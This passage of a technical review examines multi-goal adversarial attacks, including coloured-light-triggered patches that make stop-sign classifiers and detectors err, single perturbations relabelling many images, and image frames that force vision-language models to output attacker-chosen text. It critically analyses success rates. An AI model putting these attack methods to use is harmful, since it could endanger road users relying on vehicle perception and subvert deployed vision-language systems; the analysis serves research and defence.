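In more recent work, Zhao and colleagues built an attack for four tasks. On Florence-2, it met all four goals on 47.1% of images, about twice the 23.8% expected if the successes were independent (the product of the four separate rates). The successes clustered on the same images, so near misses were rare. Only 13.8% of images met exactly three goals, compared with 43% expected under independence. If meeting at least three goals counted as success, the rate would be 60.9%, below the 67% expected under independence, so clustering raises the success rate when all four goals are required but lowers it when three are enough.

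Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, generated 3D pedestrians that two detectors in a simulated car had to miss. One detector used a camera and the other combined a camera with a laser scanner.

| Detector attacked | Missed by camera detector | Missed by combined detector | Joint success | Joint success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% | 17.9% |
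| Combined only | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% | 13.1% |

The joint rates are close to the independent predictions, but they could not have been much higher, since their upper limits were 23.0% and 15.0%. These results are therefore weak evidence against clustering. When Li and colleagues attacked both detectors together, the joint rate rose to 64.0%. Each detector must have missed at least that share of the pedestrians, so much of the gain came from meeting the neglected goal more often.

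The effective number of goals is a measure of clustering. It is the number of independent goals that would give the same joint rate if each succeeded at the average rate, and it equals the logarithm of the joint rate divided by the logarithm of the average rate. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) applies the idea to the permissions that language models assign to software tools. A model that granted too much permission in one decision tended to do so in others, so 60 decisions behaved like about five independent ones.

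By this measure, VGG16's ten images behaved like 9.8 independent goals and LeNet's ten like 2.6. The four tasks on Florence-2 behaved like 2.2, and the four models of different architectures like 1.7. LeNet's number was 2.6 with four images and 2.5 with five. Because it barely changed between four and ten images, the fall in joint success over that range, from 28.72% to 4.30%, came almost entirely from the fall in average success.

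### Reading a curve of success against goals

A curve of joint success alone is not enough to determine whether success falls because the goals compete or only because all of them must be met at once. With ten goals, a joint rate of 22.4% is compatible with an average success rate per goal anywhere from 22.4%, if every failed trial misses all ten goals, to 92.2%, if every failed trial misses just one. A falling joint rate therefore doesn't prove that goals compete, and that includes the decline that Jiang and colleagues predict in their second theorem.

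Requiring every goal at once lowers the joint success rate but not the average per-goal rate. A fall in the average therefore means that the goals compete, provided the added goals are as hard as the original ones and the attacker searches equally thoroughly at every goal count. Multiplying the per-goal rates gives the joint rate expected if successes are independent. If the actual joint rate matches this product, compounding accounts for the gap between average and joint success. If it is higher, successes tend to occur together.

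A joint rate below the product of the individual rates suggests that the attack meets one goal by giving up another in the same trial. This happens with the two classifiers when one changes its output if a pixel gets brighter and the other if the same pixel gets darker. An attacker who brightens the pixel in half the trials and darkens it in the other half meets each goal 50% of the time. The product is 25%, but the joint rate is zero. Competition between goals can therefore lower joint success by making the successes fall in different trials, as well as by lowering the average success rate.

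When per-goal success rates differ widely, a prediction of the joint rate should multiply the rates themselves instead of raising their average to a power. Two goals with success rates of 90% and 10% average 50%, which would predict a joint rate of 25%. Their product is 9%, and the joint rate cannot exceed 10%. In an extreme case from Hu and colleagues, an attack succeeded on image classification 82.71% of the time but never on captions, so it met both goals on none of 214 images. The caption failures explain that result without any compounding or competition between the goals.

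Joint success rates near zero are hard to interpret even when all goals are equally hard. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* repeated Wang and colleagues' group experiment on a classifier trained to resist attacks. Joint success was mostly zero, which the paper takes as a sign that one perturbation can hardly fool every image. But with eight images per group and equal weights, the average success rate per image was 30.34%. If successes were independent, the perturbation would fool all eight images in about one group out of 14,000, and there were only 1,250 groups. The average is more informative. It fell from 37.52% with four images per group to 24.31% with twenty, which does indicate competition between goals.

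Per-goal success rates are sometimes enough to estimate the joint rate. Sun and colleagues tested speech recognition and speaker recognition on recordings from different datasets, so we cannot tell from their results how often a single recording met both goals. But the attack met the speaker goal at least 99.9% of the time. If that also holds for the speech recordings, joint success is at most 0.1 percentage points below the speech success rate, which ranged from 60% to 100% across recognisers.

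When per-goal success rates are in the middle of the range, the joint success rate has to be counted directly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a varied pool of 20 digit classifiers on labels from one shared teacher model. The success rate against individual classifiers did not noticeably fall, but an attacker needed substantially fewer distinct inputs to fool 85% of the pool. The classifiers' weaknesses overlapped more after this training, which could not be seen from the individual rates.

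Checking the goals in pairs isn't enough either. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), which studies errors in tasks with several steps, constructs a case in which every pair of errors is positively correlated. In that case, 96% of tasks contain at least one error, compared with 87.5% under independence, even though positive correlation would be expected to concentrate the errors in fewer tasks.

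## What happens when one patch must act differently under different lighting?

Lighting changes what a camera records, so a patch that works at noon may fail at dusk. An attacker may want the same wrong label in every light, or a different result in each. If the label is the same, a change to the patch that helps under one light often helps under the others, but to get different results, the change in lighting must itself change the model's output.

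The two-pixel classifier shows how a fixed patch can make that possible. Suppose a patch changes pixel a from 0.6 to 0.55 and pixel b from 0.5 to 0.53. Stop now scores 1.10 and yield 1.06, so the output is still "stop". A coloured light that adds 0.05 to b raises yield to 1.16, and the output becomes "yield". Dusk, which dims both pixels by a fifth, lowers stop to 0.88 and yield to about 0.85. Both are below speed limit's constant score of 0.9, so the output becomes "speed limit". Without the patch, the classifier outputs "stop" in all three lights. The patch moves the image close to two boundaries, and each change in light moves it across one of them.

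### One wrong label under every light

The standard method for a constant wrong label is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. They choose a range of conditions, such as angles, distances and brightness levels, and look for the δ that maximises

the average over random t of log P(y* | t(x + δ)),

where t is one random condition and y* is the wrong label. Each optimisation step draws new conditions and follows the average gradient. A penalty keeps the visible change small.

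On 1,000 photographs, each with a random target label, the method succeeded in 96.4% of random conditions, which included lightening and darkening. On simulated 3D objects, it succeeded in 83.4%. A 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a printed baseball was classified as an espresso in 59. These are all average success rates, and the turtle would fail a rule that required the wrong label in every photograph.

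Athalye and colleagues also observed that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, which is consistent with the intersection argument. If the perturbation's size is capped, an attacker who prepares for more conditions may therefore do worse in each. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trained patches to hide cars from a detector in images taken from above. Adding simulated weather to the training did not necessarily improve the patches and sometimes made them worse.

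Ignoring lighting also lowers attack success. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a clothing pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors. In simulated street scenes, the pattern succeeded 84.95% of the time against YOLOv5, a common object detector, but only 71.24% when optimised under uniform lighting. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes patches that lose their effect once a simulator lights them like the rest of the scene. Optimising a patch under simulated conditions probably helps if they resemble the test conditions and otherwise wastes budget.

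Physical tests have given conflicting results on whether patches work better in bright or dim light. The printed *MotionPatch* pattern worked better by day, when the detector found the pedestrian in 7.5% of video frames, compared with 25.4% in near darkness. But *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which tested 30 types of patch at five light levels, found that attacks got weaker as the light got stronger.

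An average can also hide the conditions in which a patch fails. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-PGA* that minimising the average loss ignores its variance, so the loss can stay high and the attack can fail under some conditions, including changed lighting. They search for the worst conditions and train on them. This lowered the average precision of vehicle detectors by about 6% more than the best competing method, in simulation and in physical tests. Different conditions can also require conflicting changes to the patch, even when there is only one wrong label. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports such conflicts between viewpoints and removes the overlapping parts of their gradients. Most physical studies test only a few sampled conditions (*AdvScene*, 2026), so they would miss failures of this kind.

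### A different result under each light

Jiang and colleagues built patches that leave a stop sign readable in ordinary light but cause a different error under each coloured light. A system can therefore pass a test with the patch in full view and still fail when a coloured light is turned on. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) raises this problem for triggered attacks in general.

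In simulation, a mask of uniform colour represents the light. The loss has one term for each colour and one for normal behaviour without the mask, usually with equal weights. Each term averages over many images and over random changes in size, angle, colour and light strength, so each goal is an expectation over transformation with its own target.

The main experiments used two colours. The attack had to make five classifiers, trained on photographs of German traffic signs, label a stop sign as "no vehicles" under blue light and "pedestrians" under green. This was tested on 5,000 images not used to make the patch. The attack also had to make three object detectors, trained on the COCO collection of everyday photographs, miss the sign under one colour and report a traffic light under the other, on 2,000 street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. An attack counted as a success only if it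 met both of these requirements and the model also behaved normally without coloured light, making three requirements in all.

| Model | Normal behaviour | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 95.2% | 82.1% | 80.9% | 70.9% |
| VGG-16 | 100.0% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.9% | 87.3% | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 70.1% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 62.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 78.2% | 81.8% | 83.6% | 64.1% |
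| YOLOv3 (detector) | 100.0% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| YOLOv5 (detector) | 95.4% | 75.4% | 91.2% | 71.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 100.0% | 85.1% | 90.6% | 80.3% |

For both ResNets and MobileNetV2, the requirement that failed most often was reading the sign correctly without coloured light. ResNet-50 made the wanted error under green light almost every time, but it met this requirement on only 74.9% of images, so its joint success could not exceed that figure. The patch may not have caused some of those misreadings, since a classifier also makes mistakes on clean signs.

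The goal columns most likely count only the result under coloured light, which differs from the paper's own definition. Jiang and colleagues define a goal's success rate as the share of images on which the goal is met under its light and the model behaves normally without it. By that definition, no goal's rate can exceed the rate of normal behaviour, yet both do for ResNet-50. The rates also cannot be shares of only the images that passed the normal test, because that would limit joint success for ResNet-101 to 80% of 70.1%, or 56%, and the reported rate is 62.3%.

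On that reading, if the requirements were independent, the joint rate would be 65.2% for ResNet-50, almost exactly the measured rate, and 94.1% for VGG-16, slightly below the measured rate. For VGG-13, ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, the measured rates are 6 to 11 points above the independent prediction, so successes clustered on the same images. The calculation is only approximate for the detectors, because their normal behaviour is measured by mean average precision, which scores the quality of detections, rather than by a share of images.

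### Strength, colour and area

Joint success depended heavily on how bright the simulated lights were.

| Blue light | Green light | VGG-16 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| quarter strength | quarter strength | 14.7% | 0.3% |
| full strength | quarter strength | 63.9% | 11.0% |
| quarter strength | full strength | 45.5% | 37.2% |
| full strength | full strength | 95.9% | 84.7% |

As a light weakens, the lit image becomes more like the unlit one, so goals that are compatible under strong light become harder to combine. At zero strength they are impossible to combine, because the two images are identical and can get only one label. The two lights also have to differ from each other, so strengthening one does not always help. With Mono2, a model that estimates distances, joint success was 47.6% with both lights at quarter strength, but fell to 25.8% when only the blue light was raised to full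 strength.

The choice of colours mattered about as much. Jiang and colleagues kept the same two goals and tried all twelve ways of assigning two of four colours (blue, green, orange and purple) to them. Joint success on VGG-16 ranged from 29.7% to 95.9%. Swapping blue and green between the goals reduced joint success from 95.9% to 69.2% on VGG-16 and from 80.3% to 40.7% on Faster R-CNN.

The main results used the colour pairing that worked best, of the twelve tested, against VGG-16, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Averaged over all twelve pairings, joint success was 52% on VGG-16, 61% on YOLOv3 and 52% on Faster R-CNN. An attacker should expect something near the main results if they can choose the colours, and something nearer the averages if not.

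Attack success mostly rose with patch size across four sizes up to 180 × 180 pixels, and a 20 × 20 patch rarely worked on either VGG-16 or YOLOv3. However, a 70 × 170 patch reached 60.4% success, while a 120 × 120 patch, with a fifth more area, reached only 53.2%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that position matters too, but the patches also differed in shape, so the test can't separate the effects of position and shape. The result still shows that area alone is an incomplete measure of the budget.

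### From two lights to eight

To test more goals, Jiang and colleagues drew 100 KITTI images, combined colours and goals at random, and averaged eight runs. They counted an image as a success only if the detector behaved normally without coloured light and gave the wanted result under every colour. Joint success fell gradually as they added lights, reaching 4.7% with seven, and the attack failed with eight.

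With seven lights and the normal state, the patch must meet eight requirements. If these were independent, a success rate of about 68% on each would give a joint success rate of 4.7%. Joint success can therefore be close to zero even when the patch does what the attacker wants under most lights.

Joint success fell further than compounding from the two-light results predicts. The test with more lights used random combinations, so the average pairing is a fairer starting point than the best one. For YOLOv3, the average pairing's success is equivalent to meeting each requirement about 85% of the time, which implies 27% joint success on the eight requirements at seven lights. The same calculation for Faster R-CNN gives 18%. The best pairing on YOLOv3 met its three requirements together 85.9% of the time, equivalent to 95% on each, which would imply 67% on eight. The measured 4.7% is lower than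 all of these estimates, so the requirements probably got harder to meet as their number grew.

Success may fall because the goals compete for the patch's pixels. It may also fall because the lights become more alike as more are added, since seven colours cannot all differ as much as blue and green do. The added target labels may also have been harder to produce than the original ones. Separating these causes would require measuring the success rate under each light for each number of goals, with the original colours and targets held fixed.

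The failure at eight lights is weaker evidence of a limit than it may seem. If each of nine requirements held 68% of the time independently, all nine would hold about 3% of the time, so the success rate was already close to zero. All the images in a run share one patch, so eight runs are closer to eight independent trials than to 800. A mean of 4.7% could come from one run with 38% success and seven with none.

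An unfinished search could also lower the success rate. On all three detectors, producing an effective patch took more iterations as the number of goals grew. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch might achieve more than their results show, and their theorem sets no limit at eight. A better search or a larger patch might succeed more often.

### Which effects can share a patch

Some of the experiments varied the kind of goal but kept the number at two. In these, a nearby object replaced the coloured light as the trigger, and the patch had to produce one result when the object was present and another when it was absent. Jiang and colleagues compared patches that switch from normal behaviour to an attack, from one attack effect to another, and from an attack back to normal. The table gives joint success for a detector, a model that lists all the objects in an image, and a segmentation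 model.

| Model and images | Normal to attack | Attack to other attack | Attack to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 85.4% | 41.6% | 84.7% |
| ML-GCN, VOC 2007 | 88.7% | 46.4% | 90.4% |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 92.1% | 90.7% | 93.0% |

On YOLOv3, joint success halved when a second attack effect replaced the normal state, even though the number of goals stayed the same. Normal behaviour is usually easy to preserve because it is the only goal that an unpatched sign already meets. The two attack effects were hiding the sign and making it look like a fire hydrant. Most of the loss occurred with the trigger present, where success was 43.6%, compared with 85.8% without it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that causing a particular wrong label takes more of the budget than hiding an object, and that combining the two effects lowers success further. How much each cause contributed is unknown,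 because measuring that would require the success rate of each effect in its own patch.

The exchange had little effect on the segmentation model. The comparison between tasks is loose, because the segmentation model's two attack effects were the labels "traffic light" and "building", and its trigger was a traffic cone instead of the detector's frisbee. The proposed explanation is that segmentation models label each pixel partly by its surroundings, which gives a nearby object more influence. Differences of a point or two in these results mean little, since the reported joint rate for switching between attacks on DeepLabV3 with another dataset is 95.9%, higher than the 95.2% for one of the two conditions it has to satisfy.

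Opposite outputs are not necessarily hard to combine. In simulated tests on four models that estimate distance, the patch had to make an obstacle seem nearer under red light and farther under green, and leave the estimate unchanged otherwise. Joint success ranged from 56% to 85%. The lights apparently changed the input enough for one pattern to shift the estimate in either direction.

Covering part of the patch switched it between goals much less reliably than changing the color of the light. On YOLOv3, Jiang and colleagues assigned one goal to covering the top and the other to covering the bottom. The patch met one goal 95.4% of the time and the other 5.9%, for a joint rate of 5.2%. Covering the left and right sides instead gave a joint rate of 15.6%. With blue and green light, the joint rate was 85.9%, again with two goals and a normal state.

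### Outdoors

Jiang and colleagues then printed the patches and tested them on a closed road with real coloured light. They measured joint success by keeping the camera still and switching the lights in front of it. They also drove towards the sign, but each moment of a drive has only one lighting condition, so those runs gave only a separate success rate for each goal.

At twilight, joint success was 45.5% on YOLOv3, 48.7% on YOLOv5 and 36.7% on Faster R-CNN, well below the 72% to 86% in simulation. The paper suggests that the rates were lower because the real light did not match the simulated colour and its strength was hard to control. Changing the camera made little difference, with joint success between 48.7% and 54.4% across three cameras. The time of day made a very large difference, as these results for YOLOv5 show.

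| Time | Normal behaviour | Wrong label | Sign hidden | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 97.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% |
| Twilight | 83.8% | 58.8% | 96.7% | 48.7% |
| Night | 7.0% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 3.6% |

By day, the attack failed because sunlight overpowered the coloured light, so the sign stayed in its normal state. At night, it failed the requirement of normal behaviour because the detector could hardly recognise the sign even without coloured light. Much of the 73.1% for hiding the sign at night may therefore not be due to the patch, since a detector that already misses a sign in the dark will often miss it under coloured light too. Training included random variation in light strength, but not enough to cover a whole day.

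The problem with the definition of the goal rates is also clearest in the night results, because 73.1% is more than ten times the rate of normal behaviour. At twilight, Faster R-CNN's rates for the two goals were 69.2% and 96.1%, so if they came from the same frames, at least 65% of frames met both goals. Joint success of 36.7% would then mean that normal behaviour failed on more than a quarter of all frames, although its score was 93.7%. The rates may come from different sets of frames, so they should not be multiplied or compared closely.

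Broader physical tests would help, but they are rare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises the field for reporting isolated successes and calls for controlled tests that account for lighting, pose, clothing, and the patch's position and size.

### A separate perturbation for each light

An attacker who can change the perturbation when the light changes does not need to compromise. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) altered the light falling on an object rather than the object itself. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice leaves coloured stripes in the picture. In physical tests, these stripes made a classifier label a coffee mug as "perfume" in 84% of images taken from varied camera positions.

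Sayles and colleagues sought the same wrong label under varying background light, but expectation over transformation did not converge when they averaged over widely varying light. A single signal that works across the whole range may still exist, but their search did not find one. They instead computed a set of signals, each for a narrow interval of background light, and proposed switching between them to match the surroundings. Each signal then has to work only within its own interval, so the intervals don't have to share one budget. A printed patch can't be switched this way because its pattern is fixed.

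Computing a separate perturbation for each light level removes the competition between levels, but some levels are still harder to attack in. In *SLAP* (2020), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues projected patterns onto a stop sign and computed a new one for each of five levels of background light. In brighter light, the projector could produce fewer colours on the sign, which in effect reduced its budget. From the dimmest setting to the brightest, the attack's final loss rose from 0.09 to 1.80 for YOLOv3 and from 0.01 to 9.12 for a traffic-sign classifier. In dim light, the projections defeated three of the four models more than 99% of the time. Competition between light levels cannot explain the rise in loss, because each pattern was computed for only one level.

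## How many different labels can one perturbation carry?

Jiang and colleagues' patches rarely met every goal under seven coloured lights, and they failed under eight. All of those labels were for one sign, so the goals differed only in the colour of the light. One perturbation can carry many more labels when each label is for a different image. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) found single perturbations that gave each of about 160 images its chosen label. But in *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) needed a perturbation that also worked on images it had not been optimised on, and their success rates had dropped below one half by nine labels.

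### Two images that swap labels

This kind of attack is surprising because it can be impossible against a linear classifier. Suppose the two-pixel classifier labels an image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 "stop", and an image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 "yield". An attacker wants one perturbation that swaps the two labels. It would have to raise b by over 0.1 more than a for the first image and raise a by over 0.1 more than b for the second, which no single perturbation can do, however large the budget.

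Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) explain in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* that a perturbation's effect can depend on the image because deep networks are nonlinear. In a linear model, a perturbation adds the same amount to a label's score whatever the image, so it can favour one label over another but cannot change how the model processes the image. In a deep network, the same perturbation can raise the score for "yield" on one image and for "stop" on another.

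### A label for each of 160 images

Fort attacked ResNet-50, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The images were small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Fort drew a random target label for each image and minimised the average loss over the batch. After 200 steps, the attack met every goal in batches of up to about 160 images.

In larger batches, more images reached their target labels, but they made up a smaller share of the batch. Fort suggests that the search favoured the easier images. The loss also keeps rewarding extra confidence on images that already have their target label, which makes the search improve the others less. Counts from large batches therefore overstate how many images an attacker could pick in advance and be sure of relabelling. The capacity, meaning the largest number of goals that one perturbation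 can meet within a given budget, may also be higher than 160, because a longer search might have succeeded on a larger batch.

Fort also set no limit on the size of the perturbations, and in the resolution tests even the smallest had L∞ norms well above 8/255, a standard limit in the field. Wang and colleagues' universal perturbations had a fixed size limit and a shorter search. They fooled VGG16 on every image in only 22% of groups of ten, even though any wrong label counted as success. The number of images alone is a poor measure of difficulty when the size limit and the search differ this much.

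Higher resolutions also allowed more simultaneous successes, with a smaller L∞ norm and about the same L2 norm. Fort enlarged the photographs to various resolutions, added a perturbation of the same resolution, and rescaled the result to 224 × 224 for the network. The perturbation had 3,072 adjustable values at 32 × 32 and 150,528 at 224 × 224, although enlarging the photographs added no detail to them.

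The attack worked equally well on random noise and on photographs. A network trained on shuffled labels was easier to attack than one trained on real labels, and averaging several networks' outputs made the attack harder.

The images had to differ from one another. Fort made 64 copies of one image, added different random noise to each, and tried to find one perturbation that would give them 64 random labels. With slight noise the attack failed, because the copies were almost the same input. With enough noise (a standard deviation of about 0.3) the copies were as easy to attack as 64 separate images, but the network no longer recognised the original subject. Jiang and colleagues had the same difficulty with weak coloured lights.

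A single image can still carry many labels if something else changes the input enough. In one example, Fort varied the strength of the perturbation. Adding the same pattern to a picture of a container ship once, twice and so on up to ten times produced ten different labels, all chosen by the attacker.

### Estimating the number of regions

Fort also offers a rough model of why so many goals can fit together. Suppose an attacker can choose among N perturbations. Each gives every image some label, with all C labels equally likely and the images independent of one another. A given perturbation then has a 1/C chance of producing the target label on one image and a (1/C)ⁿ chance of doing so on all n. The attacker can expect at least one perturbation to work if N × (1/C)ⁿ is at least 1. Taking logarithms gives the largest number of images:

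n = log N / log C

N is unknown, so Fort takes n from the experiments and calculates N = Cⁿ. With C = 1,000, attacking 100 images implies N = 10³⁰⁰, and attacking 160 implies N = 10⁴⁸⁰. Fort interprets N as the number of regions around each image in which the network confidently outputs some label. If there are that many, a defender cannot add an example from each to the training data.

The assumptions are strong, since real networks output some labels more readily than others and a perturbation tends to affect similar images in similar ways. The model also assumes that every candidate perturbation moves every image into a confident region, and that a search can find the one that works. Because Fort calculated N from n, the attack's success does not test the formula.

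The step from perturbations to regions is weaker still. Suppose one image's label depends only on pixel a and another's only on pixel b, with 1,000 regions along each. The attacker can then choose any of the million pairs of labels, although each image has only 1,000 regions around it. By the same reasoning, 160 images whose labels each depend on a separate direction would need only 1,000 regions each to allow 10⁴⁸⁰ combinations. That figure is therefore better understood as the number of label combinations that perturbations can produce across all the images, and the number of regions around any one image could be far smaller.

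The effect of resolution is also hard to fit into the model. Fort judged by eye that the number of successes grew with the logarithm of the resolution. In the formula, this would mean that N grows as a power of the resolution. If N instead grew exponentially with the number of pixels, doubling the resolution would quadruple the number of images, which is much faster than Fort saw.

### A label for each class of image

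Fort's perturbations only had to work on the images used to make them. Li and colleagues assigned a different target text to each class of image, so that any picture of a truck, for example, should produce the text for trucks. They attacked Llava-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, three models that answer questions about images in writing. The perturbation was either a frame 6 pixels wide or four squares of 20 × 20 pixels in the corners. An attack succeeded on an image only if the model's output matched the target text exactly.

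With the frame, the average success rate on Qwen for unseen ImageNet photographs was 93% with two targets, 77% with three, 61% with four and 66% with five. With nine targets, it was 31% on Qwen and 42% on Llava.

The rise in success from 61% with four targets to 66% with five is probably noise. The published rates are consistent with 20 test images per class, or 80 images for four targets and 100 for five. Sampling error on the difference is then about seven points, even if the images are independent. An easy fifth class could also have raised the average. On the training images, success fell slightly, from 93% to 90%. For Llava with two targets, Li and colleagues report 85% in one comparison and 95% in others with apparently the same settings, so a five-point change is weak evidence of a real difference.

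Success rates on the training images show how much of the decline comes from the perturbation having to work on new images. These are the rates for the 6-pixel frame.

| Targets | Llava, training | Llava, unseen | Qwen, training | Qwen, unseen | InternVL3, training | InternVL3, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 85% | 95% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | 97% | 64% | 93% | 61% | 100% | 81% |
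| 6 | 92% | 58% | 85% | 53% | 96% | 64% |
| 8 | 75% | 41% | 55% | 26% | 96% | 61% |

As the number of targets rose from two to six, success fell by 4 to 10 points on the training images and by 27 to 40 points on unseen ones. The frame still produced most of the required texts on the images it was made for, but it relied increasingly on details that other images of the same class lacked. At eight targets, Llava and Qwen became harder to attack on the training images as well.

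More training images raise success on unseen images. With two targets on Llava and ten training images, success was 100% on those ten and 10% on unseen images. With fifty training images, the rates were 96% and 95%.

Li and colleagues also tested classes that look alike, using frames from driving videos and from cameras on robot arms. Average success on unseen frames was 62% with five driving targets and 72% with two robot targets. In the main comparison, success with two ImageNet targets was over 90% on all three models, so the similarity between classes may have lowered success by about twenty points. But each video class had only ten frames, half of them used for training, and having so few probably lowered success too. On InternVL3, the driving attack succeeded on every training frame but on only 61% of unseen frames.

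Adding classes can lower an attack's success even when all of them are sent to the same label. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks, changing each pixel by at most 15/255. When they sent one class to a chosen label, the attack worked on 73% to 77% of that class's images, depending on the network. When they sent three classes to one label, it worked on 62% to 70%. The two tests used different classes, so some of the gap may reflect harder classes. The paper reports only "limited success" in preliminary trials with several classes and several labels.

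Their perturbations also had to leave images from all other classes unaffected. When they dropped this goal, success on ResNet-50 rose from about 81% to 98%, averaged over four pairs of classes, but the share of images from other classes that also received the attacker's label rose from 18% to 75%.

### Shift and deflection

Li and colleagues explain their attack through the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers for the language part to use. Write φ for the encoder, x for an image and δ for the perturbation. Their approximation is

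φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(δ) + J·x

where J is a matrix that describes how the encoding responds to small changes around δ. The first term is the same for every image and moves all of them to a distant region of the encoder's output. They call this the dominant shift. The second term depends on the image and moves it a little further, in a direction that reflects its content. This is the semantic deflection. The attacker needs a δ whose deflections carry each class to an encoding that produces its target text.

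Measurements on Llava are consistent with this. The encodings of perturbed images were far from those of clean ones, and the encoding of a blank image with the perturbation added was in the middle of the perturbed group. Within that group, each class formed its own tight cluster. Li and colleagues found similar patterns in the other two models and with two to nine classes.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the equation is a poor approximation for whole images. They started with the perturbation alone and gradually added more of an image. The equation was accurate for small amounts, but at an image strength of 50 on their scale, the error was 91% of the encoding's length for Llava, 85% for Qwen and 41% for InternVL3. They therefore offer their account as a qualitative guide. They also worked only with digital images and full access to the models, and left lighting changes and motion blur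 to future work.

They prove one limit that does not depend on the approximation. Let L be the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch the distance between two inputs, known as its Lipschitz constant. Both images receive the same δ, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and

‖φ(xᵢ + δ) − φ(xⱼ + δ)‖ ≤ L × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

If two images are 2 units apart and their target encodings are 10 units apart, the encoder must stretch the distance by a factor of five. If it can stretch distances by at most a factor of L = 4, no single perturbation can move both images to their targets, whatever its size. Nearly identical images require a much larger stretch, which is why Fort could not separate the slightly noisy copies.

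Each added target creates new pairs to separate. Two targets form one pair and nine form 36, so the stretch required for the hardest pair can only stay the same or grow as targets are added. Like the intersection argument, this gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The bound also assumes that each target text has one particular encoding. In practice, any encoding that produces the text will do, and the regions of encodings for two texts may lie close together, so the bound could rule out attacks that work.

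### Pixel area and capacity

Li and colleagues attribute the fall in success to limited information capacity, because a small region has too few adjustable pixels to encode many separate rules. As evidence, they compare the frame (7,056 pixels) with the corner squares (1,600 pixels in total). With eight targets, the corner squares failed completely on Llava and Qwen, while the frame still worked on 41% of unseen images for Llava and 26% for Qwen.

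They also varied the size of both shapes. The table shows success on unseen images with eight targets. The pixel counts for the other four sizes are based on an image width of 300 pixels, inferred from the frame's area.

| Region | Pixels | Llava | Qwen | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners, 20 × 20 | 1,600 | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Corners, 30 × 30 | 3,600 | 37% | 33% | 54% |
| Frame, 4 wide | 4,736 | 22% | 16% | 29% |
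| Corners, 40 × 40 | 6,400 | 51% | 58% | 69% |
| Frame, 6 wide | 7,056 | 41% | 26% | 61% |
| Frame, 8 wide | 9,344 | 56% | 43% | 59% |

More area nearly always helped within each shape, but area did not reliably predict success across shapes. The largest corner squares outperformed the 6-pixel frame on all three models despite having fewer pixels, and they also outperformed the 8-pixel frame on Qwen and InternVL3. The region's shape or position must also matter, as Jiang and colleagues' results with patches suggested.

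The two zeros must reflect a failed search rather than limited capacity, because 1,600 pixels were more than enough for patches that would have scored above zero. With six targets, the small corner squares succeeded on 61% of unseen images on Llava. An attacker facing eight targets could reuse a six-target patch and ignore the other two classes, which would give an average of about 46% if the classes were equally common and about equally hard. The same calculation gives 28% on Qwen. Success was zero on the training images too, so poor generalization cannot explain the zeros either.

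The search method strongly affects success in other results too. Li and colleagues' method adjusts pixel values on a standardised scale. When they adjusted raw pixel values instead, success on Qwen with the frame and five targets fell from 66% to zero, although the set of possible perturbations was the same. A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what perturbations in a region can achieve, and a better search might raise the rates at nine targets.

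### Why one attack reaches 160 and the other fades by nine

The largest difference is that Fort's 160 goals were 160 particular images, while each of Li and colleagues' goals covered a whole class, including pictures that the attacker had never used. If each training image counts as a separate goal, as in Fort's work, Li and colleagues' attack met about 384 goals on InternVL3. Eight classes with 50 training images each make 400 pairs of an image and a text, and the frame produced the right text for 96% of them. Images of the same class share a target, which makes them easier to attack together than Fort's images, whose targets were assigned at random. Still, the comparison shows that an attack on nine classes has to meet many requirements.

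Fort could change every pixel, while the frame covered about 8% of the image. That probably helped Fort, but area per goal does not explain the gap. Fort had fewer pixels per goal, about 314 for each of 160 images, compared with 784 for each of the frame's nine classes.

Li and colleagues' attack also required a more specific output. Fort needed one label out of 1,000 to score highest, whereas a language model chooses each token (a piece of text) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Choosing among 1,000 options takes about 10 bits and choosing among 50,000 takes about 16, so the difference is modest for the one-word targets in the nine-class test.

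Longer texts add requirements of their own. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposed a rule for attacks that alter a language model's internal numbers, or activations, at some positions in its input. If the attacker controls a positions and a fraction f of the numbers at each, the longest text that the attack can dictate is

t = κ × f × a / n

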